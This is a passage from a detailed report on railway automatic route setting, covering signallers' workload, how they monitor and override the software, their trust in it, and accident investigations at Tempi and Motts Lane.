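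The quality of ARS also differs from place to place. All six signallers came from one centre, where they could leave ARS running in the rest of the area while they dealt with the platform. Some signallers elsewhere told Balfe that they could do this too, but others had to switch ARS off during disruption, so they would lose most of the benefit when they most needed it.

With only six people, the results also depend on the statistical method. The thesis found no significant difference in workload between ARS and auto-routes, and no sign that the closure affected one condition more than another. Balfe and colleagues found both effects when they reanalysed the ratings by comparing each signaller with himself, which suits the experiment better because the same people worked in every condition. The difference between ARS and manual control is the firmest result, since it was significant in both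 analyses.

### Newer measurements

Recent claims about ARS and workload often come from the companies installing it. ARS entered service at the Three Bridges control centre in December 2022, according to Rail UK's *Better together*. Railway Gazette quoted Tim Walden, a Network Rail director, as saying it would reduce signallers' workload and possible errors. He gave no measurements to support this prediction.

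A newer simulation in the Netherlands did measure signallers' workload, but with a different kind of automation. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, describe a test of automatic train operation, in which software drives the train while a driver supervises from the cab. The test covered a busy area that includes Schiphol Airport. Thirteen signallers took part, along with six dispatchers and seven drivers. (The Dutch titles are traffic controller for the signallers and network controller for the dispatchers.)

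Each team worked through two scenarios, first with ordinary trains and then with automatic ones. In one, several trains arrived six to ten minutes late. In the other, a police incident held a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed elsewhere. After each session, participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale, so these ratings are not comparable with IWS ratings.

In the late-train scenario, the signallers' average rating rose from 2.8 with ordinary trains to 3.6 with automatic ones. In the disruption scenario, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The dispatchers' ratings rose from 2.2 to 3.3 with late trains and from 3.5 to 4.0 in the disruption. The increase was statistically significant only with late trains.

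The extra work came largely from a mismatch between the software and Dutch working practices. When a train is late, a Dutch signaller normally changes the time at which its route will be set and leaves the planned times alone. An automatic train follows the planned times, so changing the plan itself became the dispatcher's job. The traffic management software in the test did not detect conflicts or suggest solutions. Signallers and dispatchers reported having more actions to perform and did not find the system acceptable for everyday use.

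In this early test, only five of the 13 signallers knew the area, the simulator had faults, and some ratings were missing. The sessions with automatic trains always came second, after the teams had already seen the scenarios. Participants said this familiarity made the later sessions easier, which should have lowered the ratings for automatic trains, but the ratings still went up.

These results show that automating a driver's work can add to a signaller's, so a fair test of any such system has to measure the workload of everyone who deals with it. The results do not contradict the British experiment, because ARS and automatic driving perform different tasks.

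### Larger areas and fewer signallers

If ARS saves a signaller effort, managers can leave the signaller with more spare time or assign them a larger area. According to Balfe, the railway introduced ARS to reduce workload so that each signaller could control a larger area. Each workstation covered in the interviews had replaced two to five older signal boxes. One signaller said that ARS had not reduced the workload at all, because it "allows management to give a signaller a bigger area".

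According to Balfe's thesis, Network Rail would use the results of the experiment to help work out how much extra track a signaller could take on with ARS. This is risky, as a simple example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose controlling one area manually takes a signaller 30 minutes of work per hour in normal running and 40 minutes during disruption. Automatic route setting (ARS) cuts this to 10 and 25 minutes. A manager then gives one signaller three such areas, because in normal running they take the same 30 minutes in total as one area did before.

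| Situation with ARS | Minutes of work per hour |
|---|---|
| All three areas normal | 30 |
| One area disrupted | 45 |
| Two areas disrupted | 60 |
| All three areas disrupted | 75 |

The signaller is busy but can cope when one area is disrupted, has no time to spare when two are, and has more than an hour's work to do each hour when three are. Under the old arrangement, three signallers would each have had 40 minutes of work. ARS can reduce the work in every area and still leave a signaller overloaded. How often this happens depends on how often disruption spreads between areas, which is common on a busy railway.

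Railnews' *4,000 jobs to go in Network Rail signalling revolution* (2011) reported a plan to replace nearly all of Britain's signal boxes and control centres, about 800 in total, with 14 large centres. This would have cut the signalling workforce by two-thirds, to 2,000, over more than two decades. Network Rail Consulting's *Operations Control & Management Systems* describes a version with 12 centres, which would cut frontline operations staff from 5,600 to potentially fewer than 1,500 and save £250 million a year. These figures were targets that depended on new traffic management software and working methods as well as automatic route setting.

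The British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reports in *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) that Network Rail has not moved all signalling to the 12 centres. In some cases, combining workstations gave a signaller an unmanageable workload, and Network Rail had to use temporary measures until it found a permanent solution. The regulator attributes this to the difficulty of observing mental workload, which can't be counted the way routes and phone calls can. In 2020, accident investigators recommended better ways of measuring and predicting mental workload, but Network Rail had still not fully achieved them by 2025.

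The Office of Rail and Road also links the design of a control centre to a collision at Hockham Road level crossing in 2016. The centre had four workstations instead of the recommended six, so staff lacked an adequate overview. A shift supervisor missed an approaching train and gave a tractor driver permission to cross. The regulator does not say whether ARS was in use there or at the combined workstations, so these cases are evidence of the danger of having too few workstations, not of the effects of ARS.

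Managers do not always install ARS and enlarge the area at the same time. Rail Engineer's *National operating strategy unveiled* describes a new workstation in north-west England that opened without ARS. The equipment was ready for it, and Network Rail could add it later if the signaller's workload justified it. ARS added in this way relieves a signaller whose area is already busy.

Staff shortages can also lead to larger areas, with or without new automation. In a draft plan, ProRail (2021), which manages the Dutch rail network, reported about 60 vacancies among some 650 signaller posts. Trains cannot run on a section of line without a qualified signaller, and the shortage had led to cancellations on 12 days in the previous year. One proposed remedy was to redraw the areas so that ProRail would need fewer workstations. The plan does not mention automation as a way to make this possible.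 But ProRail admitted that it had overworked its staff for too long, and it postponed most mergers of its control centres until at least 2025.

### Can a signaller have too little to do?

ARS could plausibly cause underload, a workload so low that a person may lose concentration or become slow to react. In normal running, the average IWS rating with ARS was 1.77, close to the bottom of the scale. Some signallers also told Balfe that they missed being directly involved in signalling trains.

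A low rating does not prove that attention has suffered. In signal boxes, Balfe saw no sign that signallers became less alert as they watched ARS, or that they trusted it too much. Laboratory studies often find that the longer people watch for rare events, the more they miss. Balfe suggests that signalling is different because the situation keeps changing and other people are involved. If a signaller overlooks a waiting train, its driver will probably call. The faults of ARS may also help, since a signaller who expects mistakes has a reason to keep watching.

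This evidence is weak, because underload was not one of the main subjects of Balfe's research. The experiment covered only 15 minutes of normal running at a time, in the evening peak, and researchers asked for a rating every two minutes. A quiet night shift would be a much better test. If the argument about faults is right, the risk could also grow as ARS improves, because signallers would have fewer reasons to step in.

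There is more evidence of underload among train drivers. Dressler and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers supervising automatic trains had too little to do. Drivers in the Dutch test named boredom, reduced attention and loss of skill as risks, but they rated their workload at about three out of seven both with and without automatic driving. The signallers in the same test complained of extra work.

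Giving signallers larger areas would keep them busier in quiet periods, but it would also add to their work during disruption. A larger area is suitable only if the signaller can still manage the workload when several parts of the area go wrong at once. Some tasks that signallers can put off, such as planning for engineering work, would fill quiet periods without adding to their work during disruption.

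## How do signallers watch and override the automation?

When trains run normally, signallers with ARS spend about half their time watching the screens and less than a tenth of it intervening. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, measured this in working control centres. Signallers on the same workstation at the same time of day differed widely, and those who intervened least reported more trust in ARS and a better understanding of it. Balfe and colleagues concluded that people's understanding of automation may affect how they use it at work more than its reliability does. Their data support this only weakly, because the study was small and could not establish causation.

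### Ninety minutes at the workstation

Balfe had made the observations for the 2010 thesis at York, Liverpool Street, Ashford and Tyneside. The study covered two workstations in each centre, one with heavy traffic through station areas and one with a depot. A researcher observed each workstation three times, always between about 4.30 and 6 pm, and noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. The 24 observations covered 21 signallers, because three happened to be on duty for two observations each. All were men with at least five years' experience of ARS.

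Each note went into one of five categories. Intervening meant pressing the trackerball's button or using the ARS keyboard, and planning meant looking something up in the timetable or the delay records. Communicating covered phone calls and conversations about the trains then running. Monitoring meant watching the screens and doing nothing else. Quiet time was anything unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper, chatting or making tea. At Tyneside, a sixth category covered level-crossing cameras, which took up 3 to 9 per cent of the signallers' time there.

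| Activity | Mean share of time (per cent) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48 | 16 | 73 |
| Intervening | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Planning | 11 | 3 | 23 |
| Communicating | 8 | 0.4 | 21 |
| Quiet time | 22 | 4 | 66 |

In 90 minutes, the average signaller spent about 43 minutes watching, 8 minutes intervening and 20 minutes on something other than signalling. An intervention with the trackerball lasted eight seconds on average, and a quiet spell at the desk lasted 20 seconds. No signaller left the workstation for three minutes or more. This fits Balfe's interviews, in which signallers said they were generally happy to leave ARS alone for two to five minutes, about long enough to fetch a cup of tea.

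The categories record what a signaller did, but not why. One man passed the time by looking up the running times of Eurostar trains, which he had nothing to do with, and this counted as planning. The researcher's presence also affected the results. Two signallers talked to her for much of the session, which raised their quiet time, and others may have stayed at their desks more than usual because she was watching.

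To check the coding, a second observer sat in on four of the sessions. In the last one, the two observers chose the same category in 80 per cent of the five-second intervals. They would sometimes have agreed by chance, since both often wrote down the commonest activities. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for the last session was 0.65, which is good agreement by the usual rule of thumb. This value implies that the observers would have agreed about 43 per cent of the time by chance. In the other three sessions kappa was only 0.52 to 0.55. The second observer knew less about signalling and had counted the use of planning keyboards as intervening.

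### The person, the workstation or the day?

Balfe and colleagues believe that how much a signaller watches and intervenes in normal running depends mainly on the signaller. At one Liverpool Street workstation, quiet time averaged 45 per cent with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, although the timetable was nearly the same on every visit. Disruption does not explain such differences. Thirteen of the 24 sessions had no problems and eight had minor ones, and the signallers in the three sessions with larger problems did not watch or intervene the most.

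The results for the three men observed twice are more mixed. One divided his time in almost the same way on two different York workstations, which suggests a personal habit. Another behaved differently in his two sessions, but one of them included disruption. The third worked the same Tyneside workstation on two days when trains ran smoothly, yet intervened far more on one day than on the other. Balfe could not account for this. Most signallers took part only once, so the data don't distinguish a lasting habit from unusual behaviour in a single session.

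### Sitting forward and sitting back

In a pilot session at Liverpool Street, the researcher distinguished five postures in a signaller as he watched the screens. In the most alert, he sat up with a hand on the trackerball and stared at one spot, usually waiting for the right moment to set a route. In the second, he kept his hand there but scanned the screens, as if he expected to step in but did not yet know where. In the third, he sat up with his hands free, often just after an intervention or on returning to the desk. In the fourth, he sat back but was clearly following the trains. In the most relaxed, he often had his hands behind his head, and the researcher could not tell whether he was looking at the screens.

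Coding five positions every five seconds for 90 minutes was not feasible, so the main study used only two. Signallers spent 21 per cent of their time in active monitoring, sitting up to watch the screens, in stretches averaging 13 seconds. They spent 27 per cent in passive monitoring, sitting back to watch, in stretches averaging 27 seconds. They tended to sit up between interventions and sit back around quiet spells.

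Earlier laboratory research had suggested that automation makes people process information passively, and so less well. Balfe and colleagues think that signallers instead sit up when they expect to make a decision, and sit back to save effort when they do not. They argue that signallers must have been taking something in during passive spells, because they often intervened straight afterwards.

This shows that passive monitoring is not the same as inattention, but not how well signallers detect problems while doing it. Interventions are evidence only of what signallers noticed. The researcher kept no record of what they missed, and could not see what was happening on the screens in enough detail to make one. Comparing the two postures would require staging the same problem many times and measuring how quickly signallers spotted it when sitting up and when sitting back.

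The simulator experiment used the same two categories. Passive monitoring took up about 41 per cent of the time with ARS, 26 per cent with auto-routes and 2 per cent under manual control. When the platform closed, signallers with ARS monitored passively much less, and their active monitoring rose to about the same level as in the other two conditions. Passive monitoring varied greatly between signallers with either kind of automation, but very little under manual control.

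Balfe and colleagues suggest that a lot of active monitoring is a sign of higher mental workload. It may be, but a signaller who has to set a route every seven seconds also has little opportunity to sit back. More tellingly, signallers under manual control took short breaks but hardly ever sat back and watched. No route would change unless they changed it. With ARS, routes appear without any action by the signaller, and sitting back to watch is an easy way to keep up with them.

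An eye tracker should be a better guide to attention than posture. The one in the simulator experiment was accurate to two or three millimetres when the wearer kept still. In a trial run, the signaller moved about and the error grew to two or three centimetres, which was too much to tell which signal he was looking at. Balfe could have asked the signallers to keep still, or used a harness, but this would have spoiled the record of their posture. The researchers instead divided the two main screens into eight areas and noted which area the signaller looked at. The 2015 paper on the experiment does not include the eye-tracking data. Eye trackers also miss what people notice in their peripheral vision, which may be a lot in a room where a changing light is often the first sign of trouble.

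### What signallers look for

In interviews, signallers said they concentrate on the parts of the screen where trains can change order, such as junctions and depot exits. At a junction they look mainly at the approaching trains, because those will need a decision. They also follow services that, from experience, they expect to cause trouble, and late trains that may get in the way of others.

Signallers also check that each train has two green signals ahead of it. If a train has only one, ARS has not yet set its next route, and the signaller starts to wonder why. Signallers watch plain line much less closely because it has no points, so ARS cannot send a train the wrong way there.

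Signallers keep up a general impression of the rest of the area. One former signaller said he remembered how the screen had looked and what it should look like next, and noticed when something had not moved. If other signallers do the same, this would help explain how a signaller who is sitting back can still catch a problem without following every train, by noticing when one does not do what he expected.

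### Why they step in before anything has gone wrong

In an older control centre, a signal stays red until the signaller clears it. If he is unsure, he can do nothing and the train will stop. With ARS, if he does nothing, the software may already have set the route. One interviewee called this "reverse thinking", because he now had to act to hold a train back, and to do so faster.

Signallers could watch and override ARS more easily if they could see what it was going to do. But the main screens show only whether a train is under its control, and its answers to queries can change at the next ten-second check. Signallers have learned which answers to believe. One said he could rely on ARS when it reported that it was holding a train until a certain time, but not when it reported that another train had priority. This makes sense, because departure times come from the timetable, whereas ARS keeps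 recalculating priority. At one Ashford workstation, signallers had to close a signalling screen to query ARS, and none did so during the observations.

Unpredictability was the most common subject in the interviews and recordings, with 53 comments from 12 people. Most signallers knew that ARS matches trains to the timetable, but few could explain how it chooses between two late trains. They had little chance to learn this, because the nine-week course for new signallers did not cover ARS and they then had to master each workstation without it.

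One signaller disagreed with the others and found ARS very predictable. He worked at the centre where ARS follows the timetable without comparing delays. Even so, he had recently seen a train take a route he did not expect. He assumed that ARS had made a mistake, then checked the timetable and found that the train's route had changed. This simpler software makes fewer decisions for signallers, but they can work out in advance what it will do.

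When a signaller cannot tell what ARS will do, stepping in early often saves work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ARS would send trains through a junction in the wrong order one time in ten, and that sorting out the result would take the signaller five minutes. Waiting to see would then create an average of 30 seconds of work, while stepping in would take about eight seconds. The signaller should therefore step in every time, even though ARS would have been right nine times out of ten, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of how often ARS goes wrong.

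Signallers also make many interventions for reasons other than uncertainty. Some make up for gaps in the timetable data, which are most common just after a new timetable comes in. Signal boxes had no formal way of reporting these gaps to the planners, who generally found out only when a delay was charged to their department. Signallers at one centre had asked for freight to be left out of ARS because it so often runs at the wrong time and disrupts other trains.

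ARS also makes decisions that signallers consider plainly wrong, especially when trains are late. According to one signaller, a train's priority rises as its delay grows, so a very late freight train can cross in front of several expresses and make them all brake. Another complained that when empty trains leave the depot early, ARS runs them straight into the station, where they hold up trains that are on time. In more serious disruption, some signallers immediately switch ARS off in the affected area, because a single unwanted route can ruin their plan.

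At the end of each observation, Balfe asked the signallers for their most common reasons for intervening. They mentioned late trains, trains in the wrong order, trains leaving a depot, and putting two trains into the same platform, which ARS is not allowed to do. Some had set routes by hand because they did not trust ARS. The 9 per cent of time spent intervening is therefore a mixture of correcting ARS, guarding against what it might do, and doing jobs it was not meant to do.

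### A safety device as a steering wheel

A reminder was originally a cap that the signaller placed over a lever or button, for instance when a train had broken down or people were working on the track. The on-screen version also blocks ARS, and signallers soon found this useful even when there was nothing to protect.

To let one train enter a station before another leaves, a signaller can put a reminder on the signal in front of the waiting train and remove it afterwards. One signaller preferred reminders because if he took the waiting train out of ARS instead, he would have to remember to route it himself. Another, on a quieter workstation, thought it easier to switch off ARS in the whole sub-area.

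The simulator experiment indicates how much signallers rely on this method. In half an hour, they applied or removed reminders an average of 27 times with ARS, 6 times with auto-routes and 4 times under manual control. The closed platform needed protecting in all three conditions, so the 20 or so extra actions must have been due to ARS. Balfe and colleagues had not expected the closure to produce such a difference. Some of the extra reminders probably just stopped ARS from sending trains to the platform. Under manual control, signallers can simply not set a route there, but with ARS they have to block every route that leads to it.

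All reminders look alike, whether they protect a track worker or only hold back a stopping train for two minutes. Signallers who remove the second kind all day may start habitually removing reminders without thinking, and under pressure could remove the wrong one. Both former signallers Balfe interviewed said that reminders should not be used in this way, but only one of the serving signallers seemed worried about it. Banning the practice would take away the most popular means of controlling ARS, so Balfe suggested a separate tool with a different name and appearance.

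### Who trusts ARS?

At the end of the observation, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from existing questionnaires on trust in automation, with small changes to suit signalling.

| Statement, in brief | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| ARS performs well in normal running | 4.57 |
| I understand how ARS works | 4.10 |
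| I understand why ARS makes its decisions | 3.10 |
| I trust ARS | 2.90 |
| ARS is as competent as a signaller | 2.29 |
| ARS performs well in disturbed conditions | 1.67 |

The signallers were thus neutral about trusting ARS, yet they used it in 23 of the 24 observations. This seems to differ from many laboratory studies, which have found that people use automation only as far as they trust it. In most of those studies the automation was either on or off, whereas a signaller can let ARS set hundreds of routes and stop it from setting one. Several interviewees also said that it was the interlocking they really trusted, so the worst they expected from ARS was a delay or a train on the wrong line.

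To compare trust with behaviour, Balfe and colleagues left out repeat observations and two sessions with significant disruption. They sorted the remaining 19 signallers into low, medium and high groups for monitoring, intervening and quiet time separately, ranking each signaller relative to others on the same workstation. For each measure, they then compared the answers of the low and high groups.

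The 8 signallers who intervened least and the 5 who intervened most differed in their responses to seven statements about ARS. Those who intervened least trusted it more overall, and agreed more strongly that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They were also more likely to say that they could rely on it, that it indicated what it was going to do, and that it would cope with a situation even if they had no reason to expect it to. Those who intervened most were more likely to call it very unpredictable.

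Signallers with a lot of quiet time found ARS easier to understand and had more confidence in decisions they were unsure about. None of the answers varied with how much signallers monitored ARS, although one might expect people who distrust a machine to watch it more closely.

### Does understanding matter more than reliability?

Reliability and competence have been the strongest influences on trust in laboratory research, much of which used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Balfe and colleagues suggest that real, safety-critical systems may be different. Two of their three statements about understanding distinguished the signallers who intervened least from those who intervened most, compared with only one of the six about reliability and competence.

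The first difficulty is the number of comparisons. Nineteen statements and three groupings make 57 tests, leaving aside a further test on a combined score for understanding. Even if trust had nothing to do with behaviour, about 5 per cent of the tests would pass at the 5 per cent level:

57 × 0.05 = 2.85

Nine tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, clearly more than the three expected by chance. The two significant results for quiet time could easily be chance, since one would be expected among 19 tests and one of the two is almost exactly at the threshold. The seven for intervening are harder to explain that way. But the tests are not independent, because a signaller who likes ARS will tend to answer every statement favourably. If the 5 men in the high group happened to include two or three who disliked it, several statements could give significant results together.

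A strict correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.09 per cent. None of the nine results meets that threshold, as the strongest has a probability of about 1.6 per cent. This correction is too severe when the answers overlap so much, but it does show that no single statement is strong evidence on its own. The claim about understanding rests on three statements.

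The difference between two out of three and one out of six is also weak evidence that a statement's subject mattered. If subject made no difference and three of the nine statements passed, at least two of the three about understanding would be among them 23 per cent of the time (in 19 of the 84 ways to pick three statements from nine).

A larger problem is that the study could hardly have detected an effect of reliability. Laboratory researchers detect one by making the automation more reliable for some people than for others. Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who used the same ARS on the same workstation, so its actual reliability was the same for all of them. The signallers also agreed almost unanimously that it performed well in normal running. Reliability therefore varied too little between them to explain why they behaved differently, but all 21 would presumably have intervened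 more if ARS had often routed trains wrongly.

The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Signallers may leave ARS alone because they understand it well enough to tell when it needs no help, or they may come to understand it by leaving it alone and seeing what it does. Some evidence from Edinburgh supports the second explanation. Signallers there at first preferred to work without ARS, but their managers insisted that they keep it on, and they gradually became better at using it and seemed to prefer it. Better programming and timetable data probably helped as well. Signallers in the study also filled in the questionnaire after the session, so one who had just spent 90 minutes correcting ARS may have called it unpredictable for that reason.

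Finally, the statements measure how well signallers think they understand ARS. The average rating for knowing how it works was 4.10, yet six of the 21 disagreed that it would always make the same decision in the same circumstances, which it does because it follows fixed rules. Those six may have been thinking of situations that looked the same to them but not to the software, but that would also be a gap in their understanding.

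The study suggests that signallers who intervene less tend to have a better opinion of ARS, and that understanding its decisions may contribute to this. It does not show that reliability matters less. A stronger test would be to explain the rules of ARS to a randomly chosen half of a group of signallers and see whether they intervened less afterwards without causing more delay.

### Too much use and too little

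Researchers call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a machine too much may leave it to do tasks it does badly (overuse), while those who trust it too little may do by hand what it would have done well (disuse). Most signallers' trust seems fairly well calibrated, in that they rely on ARS when trains are on time and take over when trains are not on time.

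Balfe and colleagues use the term "disuse" too broadly when they apply it to every intervention. A signaller who stops ARS from sending a late freight train in front of four expresses is using it properly. An intervention is disuse only if ARS would have done at least as well without it, which the observers had no way of knowing.

Signallers can stop using ARS out of boredom as well as distrust. One signaller who found it boring to watch sometimes switched it off at quiet weekends and set all the routes himself. This had no drawback because there was little traffic, and the practice may have kept his skills up.

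Overuse can likewise have little to do with trust. One interviewee said it was "better not to step in" even when ARS was about to make what he considered a stupid move. If he stopped it and a train was late, the delay would be attributed to him, whereas if he let it go ahead he could say that ARS was responsible. A signaller in one of the older recordings reasoned the same way. Most of Balfe's interviewees disagreed and thought the signaller was responsible for the trains whatever ARS did. Still, these two cases show that signallers may intervene rarely because they fear blame, as well as because they trust the software.

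One signaller reportedly turned his back on his workstation to tell colleagues how good ARS was. By the time he looked round, ARS had tangled up the trains so badly that he needed most of the shift to put things right. The story is second-hand, and the colleague who told it may have embellished it. Nobody neglected the screens for long during the observations, where the longest break from signalling at the desk was 4 minutes 35 seconds.

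### How much do Czech signallers leave to the software?

The British observations measured time, while *Intelligent Decision-Making on the Use of Support Commands in Automatic Route Setting* counted commands in records from 62 Czech stations. The software, rather than a person, gave 43 per cent of the commands for ordinary train routes and 96 per cent of those for changes to train numbers.

The software's share of the other commands was much closer to its share for train routes than to its share for train numbers. It entered 53 per cent of expected departures and made 39 per cent of the requests to use the line beyond a station in a particular direction. It set 37 per cent of routes with a speed restriction and gave only 23 per cent of the commands to close a level crossing in advance.

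The researchers attribute the gap to signallers being able to switch automatic renumbering on separately from the rest of ARS. Signallers leave renumbering on almost all the time, mainly for trains that turn round at the end of a line and need a new number, but they sometimes switch the rest off. Another reason is probably that people rarely disagree about a new number, whereas a route commits a piece of track to one train and may hold up another.

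Signallers used ARS more at stations near the edge of a control area. The correlation between automatic route setting and distance from the edge was −0.66, so distance accounts for a little over two-fifths of the variation between stations. When a train leaves the area, the software can set its route, enter its expected departure and request the line ahead at once. Leaving ARS on therefore saves more work there than in the middle of the area, where it would only set the route. The researchers estimate that 53 per cent of routes out of an area were automatic, ten percentage points above the average for all train routes. They based this on the share of expected departures entered automatically, assuming that the two commands go together.

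They describe the other correlations as close to zero, but some of their figures are considerably stronger. The correlation was −0.53 with the number of directions in which trains can leave a station, −0.39 with the number of tracks and −0.38 with the share of shunting. With 62 stations, chance would seldom produce a correlation stronger than about 0.25 in either direction. Signallers therefore seem to use ARS less at stations with complicated layouts, where it has more decisions to get wrong. The correlation with traffic volume was weaker, at −0.21. Complicated stations may also tend to lie further from the edge of an area, and separate correlations cannot show whether the layout or the location matters.

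The researchers also name attitudes to technology as an important influence, but their evidence is thin, since it comes from only two of the roughly 53 people who answered their questionnaire. Neither wanted any further automation. Asked what should never be automated, one named automatic route setting, and the other reported not using it because it was unreliable. Both had worked in traffic control for more than 30 years. Long experience may make people resistant to change, but it may also have taught these two where the software fails. The researchers did not compare their answers with the commands they gave.

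The 57 per cent of Czech train routes that people set by hand include some set while ARS was off and others set while it was on, either to overrule it or because it could not handle the train. In the British simulator, where ARS was always available, signallers set about an eighth as many routes by hand as they did under manual control. The comparison is rough because the two countries' systems differ, but it suggests that much of the Czech figure could come from periods when ARS was off. Records of when signallers switched it on and off would show whether this is so.

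## Which errors does automation remove, and which does it add?

ARS sets most routes itself, so the signaller has far fewer chances to forget a route, set it late or send a train the wrong way. But ARS also adds errors. Planners and engineers introduce some of them through the timetable data and rules they supply. Others arise when ARS sets routes for one plan while the signaller is working to another for the same trains. Signallers can still make mistakes in rare manual tasks, as they could before ARS, and the interlocking often gives no protection in these tasks.

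Official investigations at Motts Lane (2013), Bad Aibling (2016), the Cambrian lines (2017) and Tempi (2023) show how such errors happen. Investigators named ARS as a factor only at Motts Lane, where they considered it only a possible contributor to a death.

### Forgotten, late and mistaken routes

A signaller who is busy on the telephone may forget that train 2J18 from the earlier example has to turn off, or may not cancel an auto-route in time. ARS keeps checking every train against the timetable during the call, so the signaller's distraction does not cause it to miss one.

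In Balfe's simulator experiment, ARS cut the average number of routes signallers set by hand in half an hour from 254 to 31, a fall of 88 per cent. Their errors would probably fall by less, because the routes left to the signaller tend to be the difficult ones, such as those around a closed platform or for a train with no usable timetable.

Suppose that 31 of the 254 routes are difficult and the signaller sets these by hand either way. With invented error rates of one in 2,000 for easy routes and one in 100 for difficult ones, the expected number of errors in half an hour is:

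manual control: 223 ÷ 2,000 + 31 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.42

ARS: 31 ÷ 100 = 0.31

Automatic route setting (ARS) now removes only about a quarter of the errors, although it still sets 88 per cent of the routes. How much it helps depends on where signallers make their mistakes, which the experiment did not measure.

A forgotten step in setting a route led to the head-on collision at Tempi in Greece, which killed 57 people on 28 February 2023. EODASAAM, the Greek accident investigation body, describes the collision in *Head-on collision between a passenger train and a freight train in Tempi* (2025). Passenger train IC-62 left Larissa station at 23:05, 48 minutes late, with 352 people on board. At almost the same time, a freight train set off towards it from the next part of the line.

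The signaller at Larissa, whose title was station master, could have set the passenger train's route by an automated method, which would have put all the points in the correct position, according to Railway Gazette. Instead, he ordered manual operation and forgot one pair of points, so the train ran onto the track the freight train was using. The automated method appears to have been simpler than ARS. It probably moved all the points in a route the signaller had chosen, as British push-button panels have done since the 1950s.

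In *Learning from the Tempi accident*, a presentation for the European Union's railway agency, Accou (2025) considers it highly unlikely that the signaller meant to use the opposite track. He presumably believed that the points were right. The control panel could confuse less experienced operators like him. Equipment failures had given him extra tasks, and he was handling an exceptional number of calls, many of which had little to do with controlling trains. Because of the layout of his workplace, he could not talk and watch the traffic at the same time. He was also preoccupied with correcting an earlier mistake.

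The drivers might still have noticed the error, because the position of the points contradicted their orders. Investigators would have expected them to stop and contact the signaller, but there is no sign that they reacted. According to the official report, as quoted by Proto Thema (2025), the main explanation is that drivers were used to running on the opposite track. These drivers had already done so on their way into Larissa that evening.

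The spoken permission to leave was also a weak safeguard. Staff did not strictly follow the prescribed wording, and they used an open radio channel. The railway also had no arrangements for lowering the maximum speed to suit the condition of its signalling. So once the signaller had missed the points, safety depended heavily on two drivers becoming suspicious of a situation they met all the time.

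### A level crossing with two delays

Bad routing decisions by ARS often result from an earlier human mistake, such as a planner leaving out a timetable code or an engineer choosing an unsuitable weight. Unlike a signaller's slip, such a mistake affects every train that meets the same conditions. The person who made it is not there to see the result and may have changed jobs years earlier.

Bickell's Rail Engineer article on automation gives the example of a cyclist's death in 2013 at a level crossing near Witham station in Essex. Bickell does not name the crossing, but it was Motts Lane, about 700 metres beyond the station. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) published the official account, *Fatal accident at Motts Lane level crossing, Witham, Essex* (2014).

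Motts Lane had small red and green lights to tell walkers and cyclists whether a train was coming. The designers wanted the red light to come on about 40 seconds before a train arrived. A train running through Witham at 100 mph triggered it from 1.9 kilometres away. If a train stopping at Witham had triggered it from the same distance, the light would have stayed red while passengers got on and off.

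The interlocking therefore had a delay for stopping trains. After a train arrived, it kept the signal at the end of the platform red, waited 75 seconds, and then turned the crossing light red. It cleared the signal ten seconds later. The delay worked only if someone had set the route beyond that signal before the train reached the platform.

The designer of ARS apparently did not know the interlocking had this delay, and added a rule with the same purpose. Under this rule, ARS requested the route only once the train was in the platform. By then it was too late for the 75-second delay to apply, so the crossing light turned red at once. Either rule alone would have shortened the wait at the crossing, but together they made it longer.

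| Train | Method | Time at red before the train arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Runs through Witham at 100 mph | Non-stopping setting | About 40 seconds |
| Stops at Witham | Stopping setting, signaller sets the route early | 44 seconds |
| Stops at Witham | Stopping setting, ARS sets the route | At least 90 seconds |
| Stops at Witham | Non-stopping setting | At least 3 minutes 30 seconds |

Signallers, rather than ARS, caused the longest waits. Some used the non-stopping setting for every train from London. Late-running drivers had sometimes asked for a clear run through Witham, and signallers also disliked sending a train towards a red signal for no reason they could see. RAIB found no evidence that anyone had trained them to use the stopping setting between 1996 and the accident. The crossing had no telephone, so no user had ever rung the control centre to ask why the light was red for so long.

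### Did the rule cause the death?

The train that killed the cyclist did not stop at Witham. The light turned red about 45 seconds before the train arrived, much as the designers intended, so neither the ARS rule nor the wrong setting affected the warning for that train.

Any effect would have come through habit. The cyclist had used the crossing regularly for about six years, and RAIB said only that he might have learned to ignore the red light because it so often came on long before a train arrived. The causes it established were that he disregarded the warnings and that Network Rail had not replaced the crossing with a bridge, which a risk assessment had recommended in 2003. It was dark, and he may also have failed to pick out the train's headlight among the station lights, or thought the train was standing at the platform.

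Some evidence suggests that long waits encourage people to cross on red. RAIB's inspectors watched the crossing for two hours one evening in September 2013, after signallers had begun using the correct settings. Seven of the 56 people who used it crossed on red, all during the longest closure, which lasted 4 minutes 39 seconds while two trains passed. However, this was a single closure, and people may have followed one another across.

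Bickell's short account mentions the duplicated rule and the signallers' use of the wrong setting, but omits that the train was non-stopping and that RAIB was unsure whether long waits had influenced the cyclist. Someone who read only the article could easily conclude that an error in ARS killed him. The official report supports the narrower claim that a design error in ARS lengthened many waits, which may have made people less willing to obey the light.

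The ARS rule would also have made no difference to a stopping train if the signaller had chosen the non-stopping setting, because the light was already red. Some signallers used this setting for every train, so the rule probably accounted for only part of the excessive waiting before the accident. The rule mattered more after the accident, when signallers changed to the correct settings but the light still stayed red for 1.5 to 3.5 minutes for a stopping train.

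At the time of the investigation, Network Rail could not say whether its design procedures would prevent the same conflict elsewhere. The regulator's letter to RAIB (Stewart, 2017, in *RAIB Report*) records the recommendation on this point as implemented.

According to Network Rail's staff briefing *Motts Lane* (2016), engineers who alter a system that controls a level crossing must now draw a diagram of the connected systems, identify every control that applies to more than one of them, and look for ways in which the combination could fail. The briefing adds that one cause was planners changing the timetable and the length of station stops without thinking enough about the crossing. A rule that is right when an engineer writes it can therefore become wrong later, even if nobody changes the software.

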